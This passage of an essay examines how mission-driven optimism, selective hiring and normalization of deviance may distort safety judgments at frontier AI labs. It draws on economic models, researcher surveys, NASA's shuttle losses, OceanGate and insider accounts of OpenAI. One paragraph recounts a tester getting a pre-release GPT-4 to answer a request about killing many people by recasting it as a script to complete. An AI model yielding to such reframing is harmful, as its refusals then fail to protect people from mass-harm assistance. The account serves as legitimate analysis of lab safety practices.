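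Bénabou wrote in 2013 that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm. His model's central prediction, that denial spreads when it does harm and fades when it helps, would be hard to test inside a company because nobody can directly measure how much its staff value hope. The model also allows the same company to end up either realistic or in denial, so it can explain almost any lab after the fact. That makes it more useful for identifying dangerous conditions than for proving that a particular lab is deluded.

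### Hiring people who already agree

Van den Steen (2005), in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, explains how shared optimism can arise without self-deception. People start with different beliefs, and each thinks their own are right. When success depends on making correct decisions, they prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, because they trust those colleagues to "do the right thing". Managers therefore hire people who agree with them, and job seekers choose employers they agree with. Working together then brings their beliefs closer, since they learn from the same experiences.

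Modest preferences among applicants and employers can greatly change the mix of beliefs among a lab's staff, even if nobody changes their mind. Imagine 1,000 qualified researchers, of whom 200 believe that AI will soon transform the world. Half of the believers apply to a frontier lab, but only 5% of the other 800 do, so the lab has 100 believers and 40 doubters to choose from. If it hires a fifth of the believers and a tenth of the doubters, it takes on 20 believers and 4 doubters. Believers then make up 83% of the new staff, compared with 20% of the original 1,000 researchers.

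Van den Steen predicts that beliefs will be most alike among a company's more important employees, and in older and more successful companies whose employees make important decisions. Early hires matter particularly because they influence who comes later. In the published version of the paper, Van den Steen (2010) adds that a manager with strong beliefs strengthens the culture, and that the culture survives staff turnover. He also argues that strong cultures and good performance may be linked because success produces shared beliefs. If so, a thriving lab can't cite its staff's agreement as proof that its beliefs are sound.

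Agreement helps a company because people who share assumptions need less supervision. But Van den Steen finds that, from an outsider's perspective, companies on average invest too much in it. Believers expect another believer to improve the company's decisions, while an outsider who doesn't share the belief mainly sees fewer people who might notice a mistake.

People who want to work at a lab like Anthropic usually think both that AI is dangerous and that the company should build it anyway. Someone like Bengio, who holds only the first belief, is unlikely to apply. The company could therefore employ many people who worry about AI but very few who doubt its strategy. Some doubters do join, as Carlsmith did, but he too had concluded that working there was worthwhile.

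Visible agreement may also exceed real agreement. Li and Van den Steen (2019) show in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* how shared beliefs can turn into norms that people enforce even against their own views, so that the norms drift away from what members really think. They expect this to happen more in attractive organizations. Frontier labs pay well and many researchers want to work at them, so a staff member's silence in a meeting is poor evidence of agreement.

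Sorting and denial should produce different reactions to bad news. If a lab has hired optimists, they will start out more hopeful than other people but should react normally to evidence. If they are in denial, they will react too little to bad news in particular, and those with the most to lose if the company fails will react least. A lab could check which is happening by recording staff forecasts before and after a disappointing test result. Hiring a few skeptics would help against sorting but might do little against denial, because the group has strong reasons not to listen to them.

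### What researchers say about the divide

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide some evidence on sorting in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research, including seven current and four former frontier lab researchers and nine academics. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs, as Van den Steen's model predicts.

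Academia has its own pressures. One interviewee called skepticism part of academic culture, and another said that an academic who raises the idea of runaway AI progress risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab staff described nearly the opposite, saying that their leaders brought up the risks themselves and encouraged people to discuss them. That fits Bénabou's idea that attitudes pass down from the top, though here leaders seem to be passing down concern. These insiders weren't simply denying danger, since 20 of the 25 interviewees across all the groups named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

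Insiders also have a good answer to the charge that they think alike because of whom the labs hire. They may agree because they have watched the same predictions fail and learned the same lesson. A former lab researcher said that people inside had seen how fast AI improved and remembered the arguments that it wouldn't, which "just turned out to be false". AI has kept advancing quickly since the interviews, which strengthens this answer.

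But the failed predictions were mostly about what AI would be able to do. A lab that was right about that hasn't shown it can control what it builds, and if anything, faster progress makes control more urgent. Lab staff may still come to distrust outside critics in general, including those who accept that progress is fast and doubt only the safeguards. Forecasts about capabilities also get tested every few months, whereas a lab could be wrong about the risk of a catastrophe for years without finding out.

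The study can't show how much of the divide comes from hiring, because nobody recorded what the lab researchers had thought before they joined. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, about one in seven. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. They recruited others by searching for papers on AI that improves itself, which probably raised the number who took the subject seriously. One researcher coded the interviews alone, and an AI model classified people's positions for some of the comparisons. The remark about deep believers is an impression rather than a count. The researchers also didn't ask people whether they trusted their own company's safety judgments.

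*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) covers more people but provides less evidence about labs. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Field found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that its makers can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with drives of its own.

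On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap between industry and academia could easily be due to chance, since fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry. The safety researchers were an even smaller group, and most came from a single fellowship in AI safety. Field gives no separate figures for frontier labs, so the survey can't be used to tell whether staff there are unusually confident.

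Field suggests that many skeptics simply don't know the research. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

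The survey shows that experts disagree enough for hiring to produce very different workplaces. It also suggests that new arguments may do little to narrow those differences. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, ranging from a warning by a leading AI researcher to an ordinary news article, and their beliefs hardly changed. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years in a job might do. But if experts' views are usually this stable, whom a lab hires may affect its safety judgments more than anything it tells people after they arrive.

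## How other organizations with strong missions missed danger

Accident investigators can trace how an organization handled a warning over several years, which experiments and surveys rarely do. They can read old memos, question people under oath and compare what people believed with what happened. NASA lost two space shuttles and the fourteen people aboard them, and investigators examined both losses in unusual detail. Many NASA staff believed in the agency's mission, and its leaders had spent years promoting the shuttle to Congress.

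### The damaged seals

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to hold the gas in, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

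Doubts about the joint began before the shuttle first flew. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 mainly because it was cheapest, although its proposal ranked fourth on design. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol didn't think the test proved a serious problem. In late 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived its rule requiring a backup. Managers at NASA and Thiokol kept citing the backup ring as a reason to fly.

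| Flight | Damage to the rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eats 0.053 inches into a main ring | NASA's top-level review before the next flight doesn't mention it |
| February 1984 | Two main rings erode | Thiokol calculates that erosion can't exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring has sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA flies |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas gets past main rings and heats a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
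| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint loses 0.171 inches and never seals, and its backup erodes too | A NASA manager imposes a formal constraint on launches, then waives it six times in a row |

NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount of O-ring damage they would accept on the space shuttle. At first they expected none. By 1984 they accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, about 5% below the most they had tested. In April 1985, erosion reached nearly twice the supposed maximum. They attributed it to a faulty leak check, raised the pressure used in the check and kept flying.

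In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned the company's vice president of engineering that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, whose members soon complained that they couldn't get enough help. In December, before anyone had found a solution, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, the engineer who made the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." NASA's system listed the problem as closed five days before *Challenger* flew. Two NASA managers later called this a clerical error.

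### The night before the launch

The forecast for January 28 was about 26°F at launch time. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Thiokol had found in tests that cold rubber sprang back slowly. At 75°F a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers called a telephone conference and advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

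The managers at Marshall objected to Thiokol's recommendation. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission, George Hardy said that he was "appalled" by it, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later explained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

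Thiokol's staff then muted their line to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive, Jerry Mason, said it was time for a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. When the conference resumed and a NASA manager asked for other views, nobody spoke. The officials with final authority over the launch never learned of the argument.

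Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it because they had data from only a few cold launches, and some of the damaged rings had come from warm ones. When the evidence is too thin to prove either safety or danger, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

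The flight records contained better evidence than anyone on the call presented. The participants compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at anything from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because the investigators already knew to look at the cold. But anyone at NASA or Thiokol could have made the comparison that night, and apparently nobody did.

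### Vaughan on normalization of deviance

Many people concluded from the commission's report that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan largely agreed at first, but changed her mind after working through the original documents in the National Archives. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarizes her conclusion that the launch was "a mistake, not misconduct".

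The engineers who opposed the launch had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged rings in earlier years. All but two of the engineers thought the analysis they presented that night was flawed and unlikely to convince NASA. Vaughan also found that some engineers had favored launching, although only opponents testified. Boisjoly told the commission he never heard anyone in the room at Thiokol speak in favor of launching, but both accounts could be true if the supporters kept quiet.

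Vaughan also argues that managers who believed the morning launch was unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was between 40°F and 50°F. This point is weaker because those temperatures were still below the engineers' limit, but it does suggest that managers weren't desperately trying to save a few hours.

Vaughan attributes this to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. The first decision to accept damaged rings mattered most because it set the precedent for the next. Each later step was small and came with an engineering analysis. The people involved didn't notice how far they had moved.

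The danger was hard to recognize at the time because the evidence arrived piecemeal. After a damaged ring, several flights might pass without damage, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. The cold launch of January 1985 followed three freezing nights, which the engineers thought unlikely to happen again. By the middle of that year, erosion had become so common that they took it as a sign that they understood the joint. They had started using a higher-pressure leak check, which they knew would cause more erosion, and it did.

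NASA's rules made this worse. Engineers needed the same kind of rigorous numerical evidence to recommend stopping a launch as to approve one, and Boisjoly's observations of blackened grease didn't qualify. They also had to complete so much paperwork that they could reasonably feel they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan writes that conformity rather than deviance drove the decisions that led to the loss of the shuttle, since people had followed the rules.

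Information was also scattered. The 34 people on the call were at three sites and couldn't see each other. While Thiokol's staff were talking privately, people at the other two sites expected them to keep recommending against the launch, and the senior decision maker at Marshall was listing the people to call to cancel it. The engineers in Utah didn't know they had that support. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, also mentions secrecy within NASA's separate groups.

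Enthusiasm for spaceflight plays a small part in this account, at least among the people who judged the boosters. Vaughan says they had a healthy fear of the shuttle. They had called off many launches, some prayed before each one, and they felt sick near the end of the countdown. They were still confident, because they had followed the procedures. Most of the testimony from AI labs also comes from people who are afraid of what they are building. NASA's experience suggests that fear of a technology doesn't stop people from gradually accepting more risk from it.

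Enthusiasm mattered more among NASA's leaders. To win funding, they had told Congress that the shuttle would work like a bus and largely pay for itself. After only four flights they declared it operational, which made it almost impossible to stop flying for further tests. Vaughan describes them as believing anything was possible. Their promises led to a launch schedule that shaped the work of engineers who didn't share their confidence. Public advocacy can therefore affect a safety judgment even when the advocates take no part in it.

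Before Vaughan's book, the leading explanation for the Challenger disaster was groupthink, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Social scientists saw overconfidence and self-censorship at NASA, which had never lost an astronaut in flight. Vaughan's explanation overlaps with groupthink, but in Bénabou's version of groupthink people reject bad news because it is painful, while Vaughan's engineers studied it and reached the wrong conclusion. It is hard to tell from documents which of these happened, since a person who wants to keep flying can also write a reasonable analysis. Vaughan's evidence is stronger against the idea that managers were simply reckless than against motivated reasoning.

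### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

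NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles. If every flight has the same risk *p* of losing the shuttle, the chance of two or more losses is one minus the chances of no losses and of exactly one, or 1 − (1 − *p*)¹³⁵ − 135*p*(1 − *p*)¹³⁴. The table gives this chance for both estimates of *p*, along with the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, as NASA did before it lost *Challenger*.

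| | If the risk is 1 in 100 | If the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The first 24 flights are all safe | 79% | 99.98% |
| Two or more losses in 135 flights | 39% | About one in a million |

The shuttle's final record is overwhelming evidence against the managers' figure. Even someone who at first thought it a thousand times more likely than the engineers' figure should now favor the engineers' by about 400 to 1. Two losses would fit any constant risk between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 550 per flight, so the record doesn't prove that the engineers were exactly right. The risk also changed over time, since NASA modified the shuttle after each accident.

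But by January 1986 the shuttle's 24 safe flights gave almost no evidence about which estimate was right, because both made such a record likely. Mulloy's appeal to that record was therefore a very weak argument against the engineers' fears. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss.

Feynman thought the damage was the better evidence. After a ring eroded by a third of its radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three", because test rings had failed only after losing a full radius. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The builders didn't intend the beam to crack, so the crack means they have misunderstood something, and the remaining two-thirds isn't a safety margin.

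He found that standards had loosened in the same way for the shuttle's main engines. Inspectors had originally counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After cracks began to appear, NASA counted only a completely broken blade, and under that definition no engine had failed.

Engineers and managers were less clearly divided over those engines. NASA's engineers at Marshall put the risk of failure at 1 in 300 and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, yet they were far more optimistic than the consultant. These are only four estimates for one engine, and the gap could reflect different methods, but it is what we would expect if people judge their own product too favorably.

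Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they didn't talk enough to their engineers. He didn't choose between them. Some managers may have started out exaggerating and come to believe it after years of telling Congress that the shuttle was safe.

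### *Columbia*, seventeen years later

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. NASA's designers had never meant the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most of the flights for which there were usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers had come to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights.

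While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986, and couldn't do so without the pictures.

The board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. It said the agency relied on past success instead of sound engineering, discouraged professional disagreement and had become complacent through unjustified optimism. Managers were also under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and some had a screen saver that counted down to the date.

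After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joint, replaced managers and tightened its procedures. These changes seem to have fixed the seals without changing how the agency reacted to other anomalies. After *Columbia*, one of the investigation board's main proposals was an independent technical authority, which would take some safety decisions away from the managers responsible for the schedule.

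*Columbia* is the best evidence that normalization of deviance explains more than the *Challenger* accident, because Vaughan had published her theory seven years earlier. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because investigators were looking for the pattern she had described. Vaughan worked for the investigation board and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

### OceanGate and its founder

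Unlike NASA, which divided safety decisions among thousands of people, OceanGate gave most of the authority to one man. The American company took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Stockton Rush, who co-founded and ran it, promoted the company's unusual carbon-fiber submersible, piloted many of its dives and had the final say on whether it was safe. In June 2023 the submersible, *Titan*, imploded, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

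The US Coast Guard reported in August 2025 that the deaths aboard OceanGate's submersible *Titan* had been preventable. Its investigators blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace where the threat of dismissal kept people from raising safety concerns. OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he wrote a critical report on *Titan*. On a dive in 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and sensors recorded a change in the hull. The company had promoted those sensors as a safety feature, but it didn't act on the data and used the submersible again the next year.

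Rush probably believed that *Titan* was safe enough, since he staked his life on it. This case shows that sharing a risk makes people more careful only if they recognize it, which limits the common proposal that decision makers should share the risks they impose on others. OceanGate was also short of money, so belief wasn't the only reason to keep diving.

Vaughan's account doesn't fit OceanGate well. NASA's staff followed elaborate rules, while Rush avoided the independent certification that other makers of deep-diving submersibles normally sought. The large AI labs fall somewhere between the two. They have written procedures and boards, but at Anthropic the chief executive is both the main public advocate and one of the two people with the final say. OceanGate is an extreme example of what can happen when nobody can overrule such a person, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

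### Which lessons apply to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are repeating mistakes that researchers have documented in other industries for decades. AUC is a common measure of model performance, and the title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous cars. One lesson the paper lists is that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system. A model may pass every test and still cause harm because of how people use it, what other software it connects to or who is supposed to monitor it.

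They also expect that constant haste, hostility to bad news and blaming users will do the same damage at AI companies as elsewhere. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank. When its risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it collapsed. Banks don't usually attract people who want to save the world, so this case supports the view that the pursuit of profit can distort a risk estimate even without a mission.

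Kroll and colleagues write that people knew about the dangers behind such disasters beforehand but failed to act, while Vaughan found that most people at NASA honestly thought the joint was safe. This disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If people know about a danger, a company mainly needs to protect those who report it and give them some power. If they have convinced themselves there is no danger, the company also needs someone who wasn't part of the earlier decisions.

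A company can't simply copy the culture of a safer organization. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticized engineers for treating culture like an operating system they can install. Culture grows out of an organization's history and its distribution of power. It can make a junior pilot feel entitled to overrule a captain, but that works only if the airline has already decided to accept delayed flights. A lab could adopt checklists, blameless reviews and an official critic, and still override them whenever they would delay a release.

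Some technology companies have made that kind of commitment for a different purpose. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with an "error budget", an agreed limit on how much a service may fail. Once a service exceeds its limit, new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the rule, but they must explain why afterwards. This works partly because outages quickly lose the company money and customers. A lab with a similar rule for catastrophic risk would have to follow it without regular losses as a reminder.

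Kroll and colleagues reject speculation about catastrophes caused by future AI and want researchers to concentrate on harms that are already occurring. The labs' frameworks deal mostly with those possible catastrophes. The paper's organizational lessons could still apply, since an organization can get into the habit of ignoring awkward results on any subject. But the paper isn't evidence that a particular AI catastrophe is likely.

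All of these comparisons suffer from hindsight. Anyone who knows that the O-rings failed can pick Boisjoly's memo out of the files. But NASA's documents also listed many anomalies and "acceptable risks" in other parts of the shuttle, most of which never caused the loss of a shuttle. To judge how badly the managers erred, we would have to count the equally worrying memos about parts that turned out to be fine.

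Investigators also choose cases because they ended in disaster. If nine in ten ambitious organizations gradually relax their limits, investigators will find this habit in about nine in ten of the disasters they study, even if it does no harm. To tell whether it contributes to disasters, they would need to know how often it occurs in similar organizations that had no accident.

Feynman found no sign that standards had slipped in the group that checked the shuttle's flight software, even though it worked on the same shuttle as the people responsible for the boosters. A separate team tested each new version as a skeptical customer would, and treated any error as serious. This suggests that a strong mission doesn't have to lead to lower standards. However, the software group had an easier job because it could test its product fully on the ground. Managers had also begun to suggest cutting those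 expensive tests.

AI companies also lack the kind of failure record that Feynman used to check NASA's estimates. He could cite nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 of which had failed. No AI model has caused a catastrophe on the scale the labs fear, so nobody can calculate a comparable failure rate. A lab can't learn much by counting its safe releases either, because each new model differs from the last in ways that may affect the risk. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face are more informative, as the shuttle's eroded O-rings were, if staff treat them as signs of something they don't understand.

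Staff at AI companies may find gradual drift harder to notice than NASA's engineers did. The designers of the shuttle's booster had specified that its O-rings shouldn't erode at all, so any erosion departed from the design. Nobody specifies most of an AI model's behavior in advance. Suppose the written reasoning of OpenAI's next model is slightly harder to monitor than Astra's, which was already a step back. Staff could call the change acceptable because Astra caused no disaster. To notice how far they had drifted, they would have to compare each new model with a fixed standard rather than with the previous model.

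## What memoirs and reporting say about life inside technology companies

Evidence about daily life at AI labs comes mostly from former employees and from journalists who interview staff, often without naming them. These accounts are less reliable than formal accident investigations, but they cover things that experiments and economic models leave out, such as what a manager says after a walkout. Similar accounts from former employees of Facebook and of Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that closed in 2018, are useful for comparison because outsiders later checked some of their main claims.

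### Keeping up morale

Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety. Within about a week his manager, Mira Murati, called to say that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 podcast interview, he recalls Murati saying that these things happen and that the company would discuss how to stay true to its mission. People kept leaving for two or three months. In later crises, staff looked back on that time as proof that OpenAI had "been here before" and survived.

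That was true, and probably comforting. But as Adler understood it, Anthropic's founders left because they thought OpenAI had started selling its technology before it was ready to do so responsibly. The company's survival had no bearing on whether they were right.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, describes morale that came from working fast. He helped launch Codex, an AI system that writes software. In his essay "Reflections on OpenAI", he recalls working late and through most weekends, and says the team built the product in seven weeks. "I'm not sure I've ever worked on something so impactful in my life," he wrote, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*. A team like this doesn't need speeches about the mission to stay motivated, but because its motivation comes from launching products, a delay will feel like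 a loss even to people who own no shares.

Other accounts describe something closer to faith. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), told TechCrunch that some of the people she interviewed had voices "shaking from the fervor of their beliefs in AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). Fortune (2025) retells a scene from her book in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI and that getting into it would be optional. The remark makes the work sound terrifying and historic, and both can raise a group's morale.

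Vivid scenes like these can misrepresent ordinary days. When the podcast's host asked Adler about stories of Sutskever leading staff in chants of "feel the AGI", Adler said he hadn't experienced much of that. He remembered Sutskever as someone who helped people understand the stakes, and he thought the company should do more to help new employees understand them.

John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told employees they were building the most important thing humanity had ever made, and that anyone who didn't believe it should leave. Sarah Wynn-Williams pursued Facebook for a job because she believed it would change the world, and she worked there on relations with governments from 2011 to 2017. In her memoir *Careless People* (2025), she describes drafting talking points for an executive while in labor.

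OpenAI also hired for belief in its mission, but less crudely. Adler's interviewers asked which parts of the company's charter he agreed with and which he didn't. An applicant who can criticize the mission in a job interview has some reason to expect that criticism will be welcome later.

### What happens to people who bring bad news

Theranos punished employees who raised concerns. Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board, emailed chief executive Elizabeth Holmes in 2014 to say that the company was ignoring failed quality checks on its blood tests. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. His colleague Erika Cheung also left after complaining to Balwani. When the journalist John Carreyrou began investigating, Theranos used lawyers and private investigators against former employees. George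 Shultz believed Holmes over his grandson for a long time.

Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams in 2017. She says this happened after she accused her boss of sexual harassment. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says that she performed poorly and behaved badly toward colleagues, and that an investigation found her accusations unfounded. Because the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissal, it is weak evidence about how Facebook treated warnings. When her memoir came out, Meta cited her severance agreement and persuaded an arbitrator to stop her from promoting the book.

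Accounts of OpenAI mostly describe subtler harms. Adler says staff once had ways to raise concerns anonymously and see what colleagues thought of those concerns, but that these disappeared as the company grew and restricted information. He came to doubt whether people at OpenAI knew what even their own teammates believed. People are more willing to object if they know others share their worries. The night before the *Challenger* launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah didn't know they had support at the other sites.

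Some current and former employees have given more favorable reports. Four days after the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI employee Voss (2023) wrote, "I feel safe expressing myself to leadership", and praised colleagues for their openness. French-Owen, who wrote after leaving, thought safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics. He saw many people working on it, though more worked on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons than on AI that seeks power or improves itself.

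His essay prompted an online discussion in which a researcher still at OpenAI said that nobody had ever pushed back when they published work on extinction risk. A former employee replied that several of their own projects had met pushback. The current researcher then conceded that other people had probably had work blocked, but thought the larger problem was that someone who chose this work would win fewer promotions and less respect, and that most people who tried it would find OpenAI a much less pleasant place.

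Jasmine Sun, a writer who has interviewed lab researchers off the record, describes a similar penalty across Silicon Valley. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become a low-status label for people who want to slow AI down, and that it puts young people off careers in safety. Technical safety research is less affected, partly because famous scientists have endorsed safety concerns. So a researcher can probably study dangerous behavior in models without losing status, but might lose some by saying that the company should wait.

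Altman attributed his distance from the safety camp to temperament, telling the *New Yorker* that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If a chief executive finds a group of employees hard to get along with, that group may lose influence without anyone deciding to ignore it.

Seniority doesn't always help a person who raises concerns. In 2023 Sutskever told three board members that he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarizes an article Hao adapted from her book. The board had already found that Altman hadn't been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned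 within days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. Sutskever left the following year. His complaint was about whether Altman could be trusted rather than about a dangerous model, so the episode may be better evidence of what happens when someone challenges a chief executive than of what happens when someone reports a hazard.

### When someone appeals to the mission

Hao's account of OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 is one of the clearest examples of a mission shaping a safety decision. In 2019 Dario Amodei led much of the company's safety research. OpenAI had warned that its previous language model, GPT-2, could be dangerous, and a much larger one might be worse. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should therefore scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, which would give it time to make the model safe before less careful developers caught up. He wanted to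 train the model on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen counted as a large number. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but the other leaders had their own reasons for wanting a big model and supported Amodei.

OpenAI's reasoning was the same as what Zarkesh described at a different company several years later and called competitive altruism. The plan also depended on OpenAI keeping its lead private, which it didn't do for long. It began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies soon pressed for large models of their own. Hao thinks that no other company would have spent so much on scaling before ChatGPT proved it was worthwhile. Nobody can test that, but if she is right, the argument that someone else would have done it anyway was wrong for at least a couple of years.

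In the book's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), Hao describes how safety staff came to see such decisions. Several methods that made OpenAI successful had begun as safety projects, including the study of how models improve with scale and the use of human feedback to train them. Many of the people most worried about AI felt that the company had co-opted their work for purposes they opposed. Hao writes that they blamed Altman, although she also reports that Amodei had argued for the fastest course.

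Page Hedley, a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017, gives a less idealistic example. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to avert an arms race, but told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept coming back to how the company could raise more money and win. According to Tech Brew, the magazine drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei for its 2026 investigation, and argued that OpenAI had gradually abandoned its founding commitment to safety.

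OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4 look more careful in Adler's account, though he has since criticized the company. He led preparations for the model's release until the first approvals for limited use. OpenAI asked a panel of expert forecasters how different ways of launching it might affect the pace of AI development elsewhere. The staff disagreed about what they were deciding. Some wanted to know whether people could use GPT-4 itself to do harm. Others feared that the launch would start a race, a risk that testing the model could not rule out. In late 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model because, Adler says, it didn't consider GPT-4 ready, but the race still began.

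The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 before its release and saw a less impressive side of the process. OpenAI gave him a version that it expected to refuse dangerous requests. The model refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when he rewrote the question as a script for it to complete. He wondered whether the company was taking the problem seriously, then became more confident when OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model and better safeguards. Someone who had talked to him a month earlier would have recorded a much harsher judgment.

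Adler also describes decisions that did not depend on belief in the mission. If a rival allowed some use of its models without a safeguard, OpenAI gave that real weight in deciding whether to allow the same use, because the extra harm would be small. This supports the incentives account, because each such step can be reasonable while safeguards weaken across the industry. Some of Sun's interviews also support it. Among researchers who expected AI to destroy many jobs, some said they were building it because they were optimistic about what it would do for humanity, some because they thought it would arrive whatever they did, and some because they wanted to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed.

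The mission became less prominent at OpenAI over time. When Adler joined, new employees heard that OpenAI was not just a research lab but also had a product business. At a safety offsite about halfway through his four years, a speaker opened by saying that OpenAI was "not just a product company. It's also a research lab." Adler asked which of the 60 or 70 people in the room had joined before the company sold anything, and about four had. The speaker may have been describing the company as most of the room had always known it.

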